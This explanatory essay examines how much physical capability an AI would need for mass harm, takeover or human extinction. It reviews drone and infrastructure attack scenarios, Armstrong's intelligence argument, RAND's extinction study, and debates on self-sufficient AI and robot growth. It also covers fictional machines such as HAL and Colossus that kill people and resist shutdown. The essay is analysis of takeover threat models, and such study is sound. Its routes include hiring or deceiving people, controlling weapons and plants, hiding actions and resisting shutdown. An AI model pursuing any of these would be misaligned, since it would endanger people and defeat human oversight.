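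That description is fair. The killings in the film can happen only if an army builds the drones in large numbers, terrorists obtain enough of them, and governments have no adequate defence ready, and the film takes all three conditions for granted. The fact that a small drone can kill is not a reason to believe any of them. The film also gives no probability for them, so in Kaplan and Garrick's terms it depicts a hazard rather than a risk.

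Some of the elements were already real. In *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons*, Scharre (2018) wrote that several non-state groups had launched saturation attacks, which use enough drones to overwhelm a defence, in the preceding few weeks. Such attacks show that groups without an air force can use drones in large numbers, but not that software chose the targets. From the ground, a drone that selects its own target looks the same as one flown by a distant pilot, so footage of an attack seldom shows which kind was used.

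### People can refuse and equipment can fail

Someone who accepts all this evidence can still object that an AI without a body depends at every step on people and equipment it doesn't control. A hired stranger can refuse, a controller can reject a command, and a novice can ruin the experiment.

The objection is sound as a point about likelihood. *The Password Was Still the Factory Default*, a review of official records by the commentator Hammer, finds that no cyberattack has blacked out the US grid or delivered contaminated water to an American tap. When intruders reached the controller of a water booster station in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, in 2023, the operators took it offline and ran the station by hand. Even in Booz Allen's successful tests, one motor would not start remotely because someone had set it to local control.

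The objection that a machine without a body would often fail to cause physical harm does not show that it could never succeed. Machines with bodies can fail too, since a fence can contain a factory robot and a humanoid robot can fall over before it reaches anyone. The objection therefore gives no reason to treat a body as the dividing line between dangerous and harmless AI.

Refusal protects people only if whoever receives the request has a reason to refuse. A courier has no reason to refuse a parcel that looks ordinary. Many industrial controllers don't check who is sending a command, so they can't reject commands from unauthorized senders. A user who already wants to hurt someone, as Chail did, will not refuse help.

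An AI can also ask someone else if one person refuses. Jobs on RentAHuman.ai drew a median of 29 applications each, so one refusal would rarely have left a job undone. But a person who refuses may also call the police, so asking enough people doesn't make success almost certain, as using enough drones does in the ten-drone example. Suppose that each person approached has a 1% chance of agreeing to something criminal and a 5% chance of reporting it. The chance that someone agrees before anyone reports it is then at most 1 / (1 + 5), or about 17%, however many people the AI asks. These figures are invented, but they show why reporting matters more than refusal alone. Disguised errands are more worrying because they make people more likely to agree and less likely to report the request.

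Equipment rarely reports anything unless someone has set it up to, and many owners have not taken even simpler precautions. Hammer cites the US Environmental Protection Agency, which found in May 2024 that more than 70% of the water systems it had inspected since the previous September were violating basic federal cybersecurity requirements. Some had never changed the default passwords, and others had left former employees with access.

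## How much physical capability an AI takeover would need

An AI that persuades someone to plant a bomb, or wrecks a generator, has done harm without gaining control of anything. A takeover would require AI systems to get their way for years against people trying to stop them. Some writers think a sufficiently intelligent machine could do this without being strong, because humans control animals much stronger than themselves. Others object that being more intelligent than a cat isn't enough to get it into a carrier.

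### Armstrong's argument from human dominance

In *Smarter Than Us* (2014), Stuart Armstrong, then a mathematician at Oxford University, argues that humans steer the future because of their minds, although they are neither the strongest species nor the fastest. Two chapters of the short book, "Terminator versus the AI" and "Strength versus Intelligence", contrast the killer robot of the films with a machine whose advantage is its intelligence. He thinks people instinctively fear the robot when they should fear the intelligent machine. In a passage quoted in Goodreads' *Smarter Than Us Quotes*, he compares the Terminator to the "lions, tigers, and bears" that frightened our ancestors.

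His argument has four steps:

1. Humans decide the fate of animals that are stronger than they are.
2. They can do this because they are more intelligent than those animals.
3. A machine could become much more intelligent than humans.
4. Such a machine could therefore decide the fate of humans without being strong.

Armstrong's main example in *Your essential guide to the rise of the intelligent machines* (2014) is the chimpanzee. He writes that a human brain is not much bigger than a chimpanzee's, yet billions of humans have developed industry while a few hundred thousand chimpanzees use basic wooden tools. The survival of many other species now depends on what people decide to preserve.

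The chimpanzee example has two weaknesses. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, so the comparison does not show that a small increase in brain size brings great power. Chimpanzees are also only modestly stronger than humans. When researchers measured chimpanzee muscle directly, it produced about 1.35 times the force and power of human muscle of similar size, according to UMass Amherst's *Chimpanzee ‘Super Strength’ and What it Might Mean in Human Muscle Evolution*. A farmer leading a bull ten times his weight shows more clearly that the stronger animal need not be in charge.

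Armstrong argued that machines could become much more intelligent than people, pointing out that computers tend to reach human level at a task and then quickly pass it, as they did in long division and chess. This part of his case has become stronger since 2014. Binder notes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that AI systems have begun to produce original proofs on long-standing open problems in mathematics, and that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code.

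### Numbers, culture, cooperation and hands

It is harder to show that intelligence is what put humans in charge, because they have other advantages too.

Some versions of the argument avoid the problem through their definition of intelligence. *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent* defines intelligence as whatever lets an agent choose what happens, even against active opposition. A machine more intelligent than all humans would then be in control by definition, but nobody could call a machine more intelligent until it had won. The definition in Armstrong's book, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, has a milder version of this flaw. An animal with hands can achieve more goals than one without, so hands would count as part of its intelligence. Testing the argument requires a narrower definition, such as skill at reasoning, learning and planning.

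Numbers alone explain little about which species has power. Chickens outnumber people by about three to one but have no control over them. Humans also became numerous largely because they learned to farm and to treat disease, so their numbers are partly a result of their power. An AI could increase its numbers more easily than a species can, though every copy would need chips and electricity. Armstrong imagines an AI linking many copies of itself into a committee with the talents of Edison, Napoleon and Einstein.

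Culture is a stronger rival explanation. Human brains have hardly grown in the past 100,000 years, while human power over other species has increased enormously, so the increase must come mostly from knowledge and tools that people passed on. The web developer Maciej Cegłowski made a similar argument against fears of superintelligent AI. He argued that a lone genius can't do much because a civilisation's power comes from pooled intelligence and experience.

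The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published Armstrong's book, replied in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) that computers are good at pooling knowledge. It argued that a rack of servers could run many AIs as capable as Einstein, that whatever one learned could pass quickly to the rest, and that all of them could start from humanity's accumulated knowledge. This is a good answer for written knowledge but less convincing for practical skills. People have also inherited roads, mines and power stations, which an AI cannot download.

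Armstrong credits the human brain with people's ability to cooperate effectively in groups of millions. Ants also work together in huge colonies, but they can't agree on a new plan as people can, so intelligence probably matters for cooperation. But human cooperation also depends on trust, wages and laws. Copies of one AI might not need these to work with each other, but the AI would need some substitute for them to get people's help.

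Of the rival explanations for human dominance over other animals, hands pose the biggest problem for anyone applying the argument from intelligence to an AI without a body. In *Man And His Ancestor*, an old book on human evolution, Morris argued that walking upright freed the forelimbs for new uses and gave early humans an "immense motor supremacy" over other animals. Dolphins have large brains but no hands, and they have never built anything. Human history therefore contains plenty of evidence that intelligent animals with hands can control stronger animals, but no case of intelligence prevailing without a way to hold tools.

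The history of human dominance suggests that an AI could take over without superior force, but not that it could do so without dexterity and reach. It would have to get these from robots, other equipment or people.

Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* argues separately that the impulse to dominate comes from a survival instinct, which AI never evolved. Armstrong answers that an AI wouldn't need such an impulse. A very powerful spam filter might decide that killing spammers was the surest way to stop spam, and it would have a reason to prevent people from switching it off, because it couldn't filter spam while off. Both arguments concern an AI's goals and don't address how much physical capability it would need.

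### Hawking's cat and Einstein's cat

In a 2016 talk, published by Idle Words as *Superintelligence*, Cegłowski asked his audience to imagine Stephen Hawking, who was almost completely paralysed, trying to get his cat into a carrier. Hawking could study cat behaviour for his whole career and still be unable to make an unwilling cat go in. Cegłowski thinks a new AI would be in the same position, because it would sit on a server and have to talk people into doing what it wanted. It might also not understand people well, just as people can't think like cats.

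In a second version the owner is Albert Einstein, whom Cegłowski describes as burly and muscular. If the cat resisted, Einstein would have to use brute force, which has nothing to do with intelligence, and the cat might do quite well. Cegłowski concludes that even an AI with a body might have trouble making people obey it.

Hawking could have asked one of his carers to pick up the cat, which would have taken only ordinary human strength from the carer and none from him. MIRI gives a modern equivalent, in which an AI hires a person through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs. But people would have much more reason to refuse a request that would help a machine take over than a harmless request to catch a cat.

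MIRI answers that Einstein could train the cat with rewards, given time. It adds that people are easier to persuade than cats because they cooperate and act on abstract reasons. That is true, but the same abilities also make people more dangerous opponents. Unlike a cat, they could work out what an AI was planning, warn each other and cut off its electricity.

A cat that wins one struggle is still under human control. Its owner decides what it eats, whether it can breed and whether the door is open. Human intelligence also produced the carrier, which lets one person move an unwilling cat without holding on to it. Armstrong's argument is about this broader control, so Einstein losing a struggle with a cat doesn't refute it.

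Cegłowski's third animal example is a whole population of emus that was damaging farms in Australia. In the 1930s the country sent soldiers with machine guns to kill them, but the birds scattered and mostly got away. MIRI replies that repeated encounters favour the more intelligent side, as when people moved from fighting rats with clubs to using traps, poison and birth control. The emus fit this pattern better than Cegłowski suggests, because the army sent only a handful of men with two machine guns, and a bounty scheme later killed emus by the tens of thousands. But the first attempt still failed, even though humans are far more intelligent than emus. An AI might not get a second attempt if people noticed its first and shut the AI down.

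### Mass harm, takeover and extinction

People often use "AI catastrophe" for outcomes that would require very different physical means.

| Outcome | What the AI would have to do | Could it depend on human workers? |
|---|---|---|
| Mass harm | Kill or injure many people, perhaps only once | Yes, and it need not survive the attack |
| Takeover | Overcome resistance and keep control for years | Yes, as long as enough of them keep working |
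| Extinction | Leave no group of people able to survive | Only until the last stages |

An AI could cause mass harm without being able to rule anyone. The main point of *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, an essay from the campaign group Existential Risk Observatory, is that an AI could also rule people without killing many of them. The essay's example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940, which killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the country's 9 million, before the Netherlands surrendered. The Observatory argues that an AI with that sort of control could later cause human extinction by any method and at any speed.

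The Dutch example supports the claim that conquest takes far fewer deaths than extermination, but it doesn't show that conquest takes little physical capability. Germany had already invaded with an army and an air force, and the Dutch surrendered partly because it could plainly destroy more cities. Soldiers, police and officials then had to run the occupation for five years. The surrender depended on the force Germany had in reserve, which the death toll from one city doesn't measure. An AI seeking a similar surrender would need a credible threat and a way to enforce its orders afterwards.

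The 2026 International AI Safety Report found that current AI systems can't cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). To do so, they would have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting attempts to shut them down. Only access to real-world systems is a physical requirement, and it concerns reach rather than strength. AI has improved since the report came out, so it is probably closer to having these abilities.

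### RAND's extinction study

RAND's May 2025 report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, examined whether an AI could cause human extinction, the most demanding outcome, but not whether it would want to. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team, a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They then tried to disprove it by examining how AI might use nuclear weapons, pathogens and climate change.

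Nuclear weapons ranked as the least likely route to extinction. Nine countries have a little over 12,000 warheads in total. If an AI launched them all, the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter would be catastrophic, but some people would probably survive. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's usable farmland.

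Pathogens worried the team more. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. A disease would have to kill all but about one person in two million to leave only 4,000. RAND judged that a combination of pathogens could probably come close to 100% lethality and that an AI could spread them quickly around the world, but communities that had isolated themselves would be hard to reach. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, RAND could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk but could not rule it out.

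A few hundred megatons of certain industrial gases, less than the mass of plastic that people make each year, would be enough to make the whole planet uninhabitable. Carbon dioxide would not have this effect, but these gases trap far more heat and last for hundreds or thousands of years. Making 300 megatons in ten years would be hard to hide, because factories would have to produce about 82,000 tonnes every day without any inspector or customer asking what it was for. The report calls this scenario "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", as The Sociable quotes it, but adds that it is unclear what part AI would play.

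From these scenarios RAND derived four things that an AI would need in order to cause extinction:

- the objective of causing it
- control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as missile launchers or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep going without human maintainers

None of these scenarios requires a strong robot. The missiles and chemical plants supply the destructive energy, as the grid did when it wrecked the generator in the Aurora test. The pathogen scenario comes closest to needing robots, because somebody has to handle the material and reach isolated survivors. The Sociable reports that an AI could get this physical help from people or from "generally capable robotics".

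The need to survive without maintainers depends on the scenario. After a pandemic, an AI would have to hunt for survivors for months or years, with nobody left to run the power stations. In the climate scenario, the gases would keep warming the planet even if the AI shut down the day after releasing them. The Sociable lists large-scale manufacturing, concealment and the objective as the minimum capabilities for that scenario, but not survival without maintainers. Vermeer writes that an AI would fail if it lacked any of the four capabilities, but by this account one of them seems unnecessary for the scenario that came closest to refuting RAND's hypothesis.

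The Existential Risk Observatory also objects that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three methods. This is a fair criticism of any general conclusion, since ruling out some scenarios doesn't rule out others. But the Observatory doesn't name another method or estimate the probability of one, so its confidence that RAND is wrong depends on Kaplan and Garrick's extra row for scenarios nobody has thought of.

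### Self-sufficient AI

RAND's requirement that an AI survive without maintainers is now studied in its own right. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, defines this milestone as a population of AI systems, with all the equipment that supports it, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

Her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, describes the work involved. To avoid shutting down, the AIs would have to maintain power plants, data centres and the robots that looked after both. To multiply beyond what more efficient software allowed, they would have to mine pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build facilities to house them. In the long run, they would also have to find new materials and deal with any pollution they caused.

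Cotra thinks AIs would need to reach this point before killing everyone, or they would destroy themselves too. This assumes they care about their survival, or need to survive to achieve something else. An AI that was indifferent to its future could in principle release the greenhouse gases RAND describes and do nothing more. Takeover requires less physical capability than extinction, and Cotra accepts that AIs might hold power while still depending on people for important physical tasks.

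In the 2026 conversation *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, disagreed about when to expect AI to become self-sufficient. Cotra considered it more likely than not within ten years. Lee put the chance at less than 10% within 20 years. His median was 50 years, and he gave a 10% or 20% chance that it would never happen.

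If AI can't cause human extinction before it is self-sufficient, these forecasts of self-sufficiency also set an upper limit on the chance that AI causes extinction over the same period. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). That estimate is compatible with Cotra's forecast but too high for Lee's, unless AI could kill everyone before it became self-sufficient.

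### Hands, repairs and skills nobody has written down

Lee's main evidence is how slowly simpler robots have spread. Around 2020 he visited a university where Starship's delivery robots, boxes on wheels that travel at four miles an hour, were bringing people lunch. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. Six years later the company was much bigger, but the robots were not everywhere. He suspects that reliability, repairs and thin profit margins held them back. He gives Waymo as a similar example, since its technology works but the company still needs years to build up its fleet.

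The slow spread of a lunch-delivery robot may be due more to the low price of lunch delivery than to the limits of robots. Companies have far more reason to automate a chip factory. Still, the robot's slow spread is evidence that a machine can work long before it becomes common.

Lee and Cotra disagree about what most limits humanoid robots. Lee emphasises the body, especially the hand, with its many touch sensors and its ability to pick something up without crushing it. Dancing looks harder than this but is easier for a robot. Cotra thinks the bigger problem is the robot's brain. She says companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoids a year, and better AI could make those bodies much more useful. To settle the question, she would like to know whether $100 million could buy a really good robot hand, or whether nobody knows how to build one.

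Lee concedes that robots' poor hands might not matter much if the robots became cheap and reliable, because people or AIs could redesign machines with bigger knobs. He thinks the cost of repairs is just as serious a problem. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades and heal its own cuts.

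Durability matters because a robot fleet grows only if it builds robots faster than they wear out. Suppose each working robot contributes enough labour to build one new robot a year. If robots last five years, the fleet loses about a fifth of its robots each year and grows quickly. If they last six months, it loses two robots for every one it builds and soon disappears. This calculation does not include motor strength or the AI's intelligence, though a more intelligent AI might find ways to make robots last longer.

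They also disagree about practical knowledge. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and the textbooks. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers in Taiwan know things like which setting stops a particular machine from causing a fault. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on much of this knowledge before any takeover, because automating the work is profitable, and that a sufficiently capable AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

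Lee doubts that the profits are so clear. He says chip factories have probably automated most routine tasks already, and replacing the remaining workers might not make the machines run much faster. Cotra replies that the gain would come from building more factories, since demand for AI chips already strains the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Her argument about incentives is stronger, but an incentive to automate a job doesn't show that anyone can automate it within ten years.

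Cotra also thinks AI might become self-sufficient without humanoid robots. A superintelligent system could direct people and robots in laboratory work to produce tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. She finds it hard to give this a very low probability. Lee agrees that a smart enough AI would probably find some way, but thinks it might take decades. He points out that aeroplanes outperform birds in some respects, but engineers still can't build a machine that has a bird's energy efficiency and can land on a branch. Neither has much evidence. An AI that succeeded this way would need hardly any physical strength at the start.

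Lee said he would shorten his forecast if humanoids became cheaper, easier to repair and much more numerous. Cotra said she would lengthen hers if general-purpose robotics made no progress in the next few years. Google DeepMind's 2026 system is evidence that robotics is still progressing, but it provides little evidence about how long a robot's elbow motor lasts.

### How fast robots could multiply

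A few robots could not replace the world's workforce, so the timing also depends on how quickly robots could build more robots. In a rough research note, *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) call this feedback loop an industrial explosion and expect it to have three stages. AI first directs human workers, then robot factories take over the physical work, and finally very small machines do the building. A network of factories would make the parts and machines for more factories, so no robot would have to copy itself alone.

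In its note, the research group Forethought gives two estimates for the early robot factories. Both assume today's physical technology and unlimited cheap AI to run it.

One estimate starts with American manufacturing, which used about $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment in 2022 to produce $2.6 trillion of value. At that rate, it would take about 2.1 years (5.4 / 2.6) to produce as much value as its buildings and equipment are worth. Davidson and Hadshar think better management by AI could shorten this by a factor of two to four. After accounting for slow factory construction and other costs, they estimate it would take a year or less.

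The two-year figure leaves out compounding. New factories would start adding to output before the two years were up. If all the output went into new capital that began work immediately, the stock would grow at 2.6 / 5.4, or 48% a year, and double in about 1.4 years. Wear would slow this growth, so Lee's worry about repairs matters here too. If a tenth of the equipment wore out each year, the growth rate would fall to 38% and the doubling time would rise to 1.8 years.

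The other estimate is of how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night, at twice the average worker's hourly productivity, would do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. Davidson and Hadshar raise the figure to between one and two years, because somebody would have to build the extra factories, then lower it because AI would replace expensive human planners. They settle on about a year, though elsewhere in the note they say "a few years".

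Damon Binder of the funder Coefficient Giving reached a similar result using tables of what each industry buys from the others, which account for the mines and power stations that a factory depends on. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?* summarises his finding as output doubling roughly every year if labour were free, even with heavy regulation. The agreement makes the arithmetic more credible, but it isn't evidence that AI and robots can do all the work, because both calculations assume they can.

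Fewer than 100,000 humanoids existed when Davidson and Hadshar wrote. To reach 100 million, the number would have to double about ten times.

| Time for each doubling | Time to grow from 100,000 to 100 million |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 10 years |
| 2 years | 20 years |
| 6 years, as in the latest doubling of all robots | 60 years |

Lee allows 10 to 20 years to get from a first good prototype to between 100 million and a billion robots. Starting from a single robot, that takes 27 to 30 doublings, or one every four to nine months on average, which is faster than once a year. He and Cotra therefore disagree more about when a robot worth multiplying will exist than about how fast robots could multiply.

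Growth could also speed up as manufacturers gained experience. Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before its growth rate doubles. If the growth rate doubled after every three doublings of the fleet, a fleet that at first doubled every year would grow a thousandfold in a little over five years.

*The Industrial Explosion* suggests that robot populations might eventually double in days or weeks, because fruit flies can do so in days and rats in about six weeks. These examples show that physics allows complex things to multiply quickly, but flies and rats find their food ready-made, while a robot economy would have to produce its own supplies. A reader's comment on the paper adds that a solar-powered factory can copy itself only as fast as its panels collect the necessary energy. Today's panels take very roughly a year to generate the energy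 used to make them, so this limit could matter even at the start.

### How many people an AI would still need

An AI could get physical work done through people as well as robots. In Davidson and Hadshar's first stage, workers wear sensors, such as phones with cameras and microphones, and an AI uses the data to advise each of them in real time. This would require no advance in robotics. Davidson and Hadshar guess that it could raise physical output about tenfold, partly by bringing ordinary workers closer to the level of the best and partly because office workers who had lost their jobs would move to manual ones.

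Lee thinks an AI could run a whole society in a similar way a decade or more before robots could replace everyone. People would wear cameras and earpieces, and the AI would tell them exactly what to do. He hopes people wouldn't put up with it. His forecast that AI will take a long time to become self-sufficient is more reassuring about extinction than about takeover, because an AI that can't replace human workers might still be able to command them.

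How secure such an AI would be depends partly on how many people it needed. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions. She thinks a large AI civilisation with millions of robots might eventually need only thousands of people, for odd jobs that machines couldn't do. Lee thinks it would still need millions or more. Robots might do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, but somebody would have to be there for the remaining 1%, and the same is true of logging camps, telephone poles and crawl spaces all over the world.

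The difference matters because workers can stop working. An AI that relied on 10 million people in a hundred countries would have to keep most of them obedient, and a strike by electricians or miners could cripple it. If it relied on 1,000, it might manage with volunteers, or with people it could threaten one by one. Cotra thinks this number is important enough that someone should map the whole AI supply chain and track how many people it needs each year.

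In a later post in Planned Obsolescence, she describes how this dependence could end. AI production, which includes chips, power plants and everything else that AI runs on, would reach "adequacy" when machines could just barely keep it going without people. It would reach "parity" when losing the AIs would slow it more than losing the people, and "supremacy" when it would speed up if people left. She expects every country to rely on a fully automated military by the time of supremacy, and thinks AI systems could then take over easily if they wanted to. They would already have enormous physical capability, because people would have built it and given them control of it.

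## Machines that overpower people in fiction, and their effect on views of AI

In the 1970 film *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, the American president gives a computer control of the country's nuclear missiles, and the computer takes over the world without using robots. The Terminator, the muscular robot that Arnold Schwarzenegger first played in 1984, is better known. Both films are about a military computer that turns on its owners, but only *The Terminator* left viewers with the image of a physically strong machine. Researchers have used surveys, interviews and a few experiments to study whether such images change what people believe about AI. The effects they have found are mostly small or hard to interpret.

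### How the machines win in four stories

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word "robot", from a Czech word for forced labour. His robots are made of artificial flesh, not metal, and a factory sells them by the million as cheap workers. When human workers riot, people give the robots guns, and governments later use them as soldiers. By the time the robots revolt, they have the weapons and do nearly all the work. The factory's managers hold out behind an electrified fence until the robots capture the power station and the current fails. The robots take over before they are self-sufficient, in Cotra's terms. They kill everyone except one builder, then find that they can't make more robots because the general manager's wife has burned the instructions.

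In Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the computer HAL 9000 runs a spaceship. HAL learns by lip-reading that two astronauts may disconnect it, and it kills four of the five crew members. It uses one of the ship's pods to kill a man outside, switches off the life support of three who are hibernating, and refuses to let the fifth back into the ship. He gets in through an emergency airlock and removes HAL's memory modules by hand. HAL pleads with him to stop but has no way to physically restrain him.

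The designers of Colossus have made it impossible to unplug by sealing the computer inside a mountain, with its own power supply and a barrier of radiation. It discovers a similar Soviet computer and demands a connection. When the two governments cut the link, each computer launches a missile, and one destroys a Soviet oil complex before the governments give in. After that, people do the physical work. Soviet agents kill a scientist on Colossus's orders, and technicians install the cameras it uses to watch one of its designers. When engineers secretly try to disable the warheads, it sets off two of them in their silos. Colossus has the two things an AI would need to rule as a dictator does: a threat that makes people obey and a power supply that nobody can reach.

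*The Terminator* centres on a robot, but the war in its future began with a computer. A soldier from that future explains that Skynet, the computer in charge of American defences, decided to exterminate humanity and started a nuclear war. Robots from automated factories then hunted the survivors. By 2029 the humans are winning, so Skynet sends the Terminator back in time as a last resort, to kill their leader's mother before she can have him. She destroys the robot with a hydraulic press, a machine that is stronger than the robot but has no intelligence.

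In all four stories, people give machines the decisive power before the fighting starts. *Scary Robots*, by Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, describes a pattern that Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal found in English-language stories about AI. People hope that intelligent machines will give them power over others, and fear that this power will be used against them. *R.U.R.*, *Colossus* and *The Terminator* all fit, since each involves weapons that people meant to use on other people. HAL fits less well, because its crew has no enemy and depends on it for air.

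### Why storytellers give AI a body

The idea of a strong killing machine is much older than film. In Greek legend, the bronze giant Talos patrolled the shores of Crete and threw stones at invaders. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018), which Cave and Dihal helped write, calls him the first killer robot. The report draws on four workshops with more than 150 researchers, writers, officials and others.

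The report gives three reasons why fictional AI usually has a human shape. People regard themselves as the most intelligent animals, so they picture other intelligent beings, including gods and angels, as human. They also imagine machines doing human jobs, so they picture a mechanical servant as looking like a human one. Finally, film and television need bodies on the screen, and giving a machine human form is the simplest way to put it into a human drama.

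HAL and Colossus show that a film can work without a robot, although an invisible computer is harder to put on a poster. Kubrick gave HAL an actor's voice and a red lens for the audience to look at, while *Colossus* mostly shows frightened people obeying the computer.

The same images stay in use because studios prefer to finance films that resemble past successes, and newspapers with little time choose pictures that readers already know. The Royal Society found that many British news outlets used the Terminator to illustrate stories about AI safety. Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, recalls in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* that "every article that came out about our work had a Terminator in it". An editor's choice of picture can therefore add a robot to a warning about software, even when the people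 who issued the warning never mentioned one.

Not all films about AI treat strength as the danger. At one of the workshops, a researcher presented an analysis of more than 100,000 film subtitles, which found that control, or its loss, kept coming up in films about AI. In Japanese comics, the giant robot Tetsujin-28 is enormously strong but has no will of its own and obeys a remote control, so the danger depends on who is holding the controls.

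### What people recall when they think of AI

The most quoted figure about the Terminator's influence comes from a 2019 German survey, in which the Allensbach Institute asked people aged 16 and over which machines with artificial intelligence they knew from films, books or comics. Of those asked, 76% named the Terminator. Yokogawa's *Artificial Intelligence* reports a sample of 1,283 people, of whom 65% named the small, friendly robot R2-D2 and 59% the talking car K.I.T.T.

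*AI and science fiction*, a chapter of a master's thesis, cites the 76% as confirmation that the Terminator films have had a lasting effect on how the public sees AI. The survey doesn't show that, because its question was about fiction, and people can name a fictional machine without believing that anything like it will exist. A year later, a survey of 1,004 people in Bitkom's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2020) found that 20% of Germans believed machines would take over the world. Even if all of them knew the Terminator, more than half of the population would have known it without expecting a takeover.

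People mention fiction much less often when they aren't asked about it. In Britain, Cave and colleagues surveyed 1,078 people, of whom 622 described AI as they would to a friend. In *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) asked 1,936 American adults in March 2020 for the first thing that came to mind about AI. In *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*, Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022) asked 1,222 Americans that spring to describe AI in one word.

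| Survey | Answers about robots | Answers about fiction | Answers naming the Terminator or Skynet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cave and colleagues, Britain | 25% | 2% | 0.3% |
| Brewer and colleagues, US | 29% | 11% | 2% |
| Nader and colleagues, US | 37% | up to 11% | not reported |

When asked what AI brings to mind, people readily mention robots but rarely the Terminator. Their idea of a robot could come from a film or from a robot vacuum cleaner, and these answers can't show which. People who say "robot" also don't necessarily think AI must have a body. When Nader and colleagues asked directly, only 16% of people said they tended to think of AI as embodied, while 51% said it depended on the context.

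Interviews can show in more detail how people use these images. Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, interviewed 60 university students in Budapest, half in 2021–22 and half in 2024–25. None studied a technical subject, and 45 said they didn't like science fiction. The interviewers asked each student to imagine a very bad and a very good future with AI, however unlikely, and separately asked what the student actually expected.

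Students brought up science fiction unprompted in 50 of the 60 interviews. Many could sketch a bad future by naming a film, and about a third used a title as shorthand, as in "Like the Matrix!" One said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Students found good futures harder to describe. They mostly imagined improvements to existing conveniences, such as homes that clean themselves, and few could think of a film to help.

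The students expected much milder outcomes than the films depict. Most thought science fiction exaggerated real problems, while two considered it highly realistic and six considered it entirely unrealistic. The students tended to put the worst outcomes 100 to 200 years away. A few had reacted against the films' gloom and become more positive about AI.

Vicsek and Pinter conclude that fiction gives people far more material for imagining bad futures than good ones. That fits the interviews, but a sample of 60 students from one city can't show how common the pattern is. The interviewers also asked about robots and science fiction directly, which may have encouraged some of the references. And nearly everyone knew the same films, so there was no comparison group.

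### Whether viewers hold different beliefs

Surveys can also compare people's beliefs with what they know or watch. Cave and colleagues presented people with eight hopes and fears about AI, including that it "might enable computers to become more powerful than us". 44% of people had heard this idea, 30% considered it likely and 16% unlikely. 45% were concerned about it and 7% were excited.

The survey labels this idea "Uprising", but the statement mentions no revolt, robot or violence, and someone could agree with it while thinking of computers that run banks. The survey also didn't ask which films people had seen, so it can't link the fear to fiction. Less educated and poorer people were less familiar with the idea than better-off people (39% against 47%). This counts slightly against a simple link to fiction, because British tabloids often put Terminator pictures beside news about AI, which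 might be expected to make the idea most familiar to less educated and poorer people.

Nader and colleagues found that people who said they learned about AI from films, television and games were no more likely than others to believe that AI could take over the world. That belief was more common among people who thought entertainment portrayed AI realistically (108 of 455, or 24%) than among those who didn't (33 of 175, or 19%).

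That gap is weaker evidence than it looks. Nader and colleagues report a *p*-value of 0.005, meaning chance alone would produce such a result about once in 200 tries. But the counts they print give a *p*-value of about 0.19, or roughly one in five. Their figure may come from a test that also included people with no opinion about realism. Causation could also run in either direction, since people who already expect an AI takeover have a reason to call a film about one realistic.

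Among people with a definite view of AI's future, those who found entertainment realistic were also more often optimistic (83%, compared with 64% of those who didn't). So finding fictional AI believable isn't linked only to fear. Fictional AI includes the lovable Wall-E, and respondents rated *Black Mirror* and the love story *Her* as more realistic than the Terminator films.

According to the Scientific American article, a study by researchers at the University of Texas at Austin shows that entertainment strongly shapes people's perceptions of AI. If that study is the one by Nader and colleagues, who are at that university, the article overstates their result. They concluded that entertainment probably had less influence than one might first think, although they thought it could still affect people who found it realistic.

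Brewer and colleagues could better investigate cause and effect by questioning 1,205 of their respondents again after six months. They measured support for AI on a five-point scale and adjusted for each person's original view. Support did not change differently among people who watched more science fiction. Each step up in viewing, for example from a few times a month to a few times a week, was associated with a change of 0.02 points, well within chance. Each step up in following technology news was associated with a rise of 0.10 points.

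There was a more complicated pattern beneath that average. Science fiction went with growing support among people who also followed technology news, and with falling support among those who often talked about technology. Their equation gives an effect per step of viewing of

0.02 + 0.06 × *news* − 0.09 × *talk*

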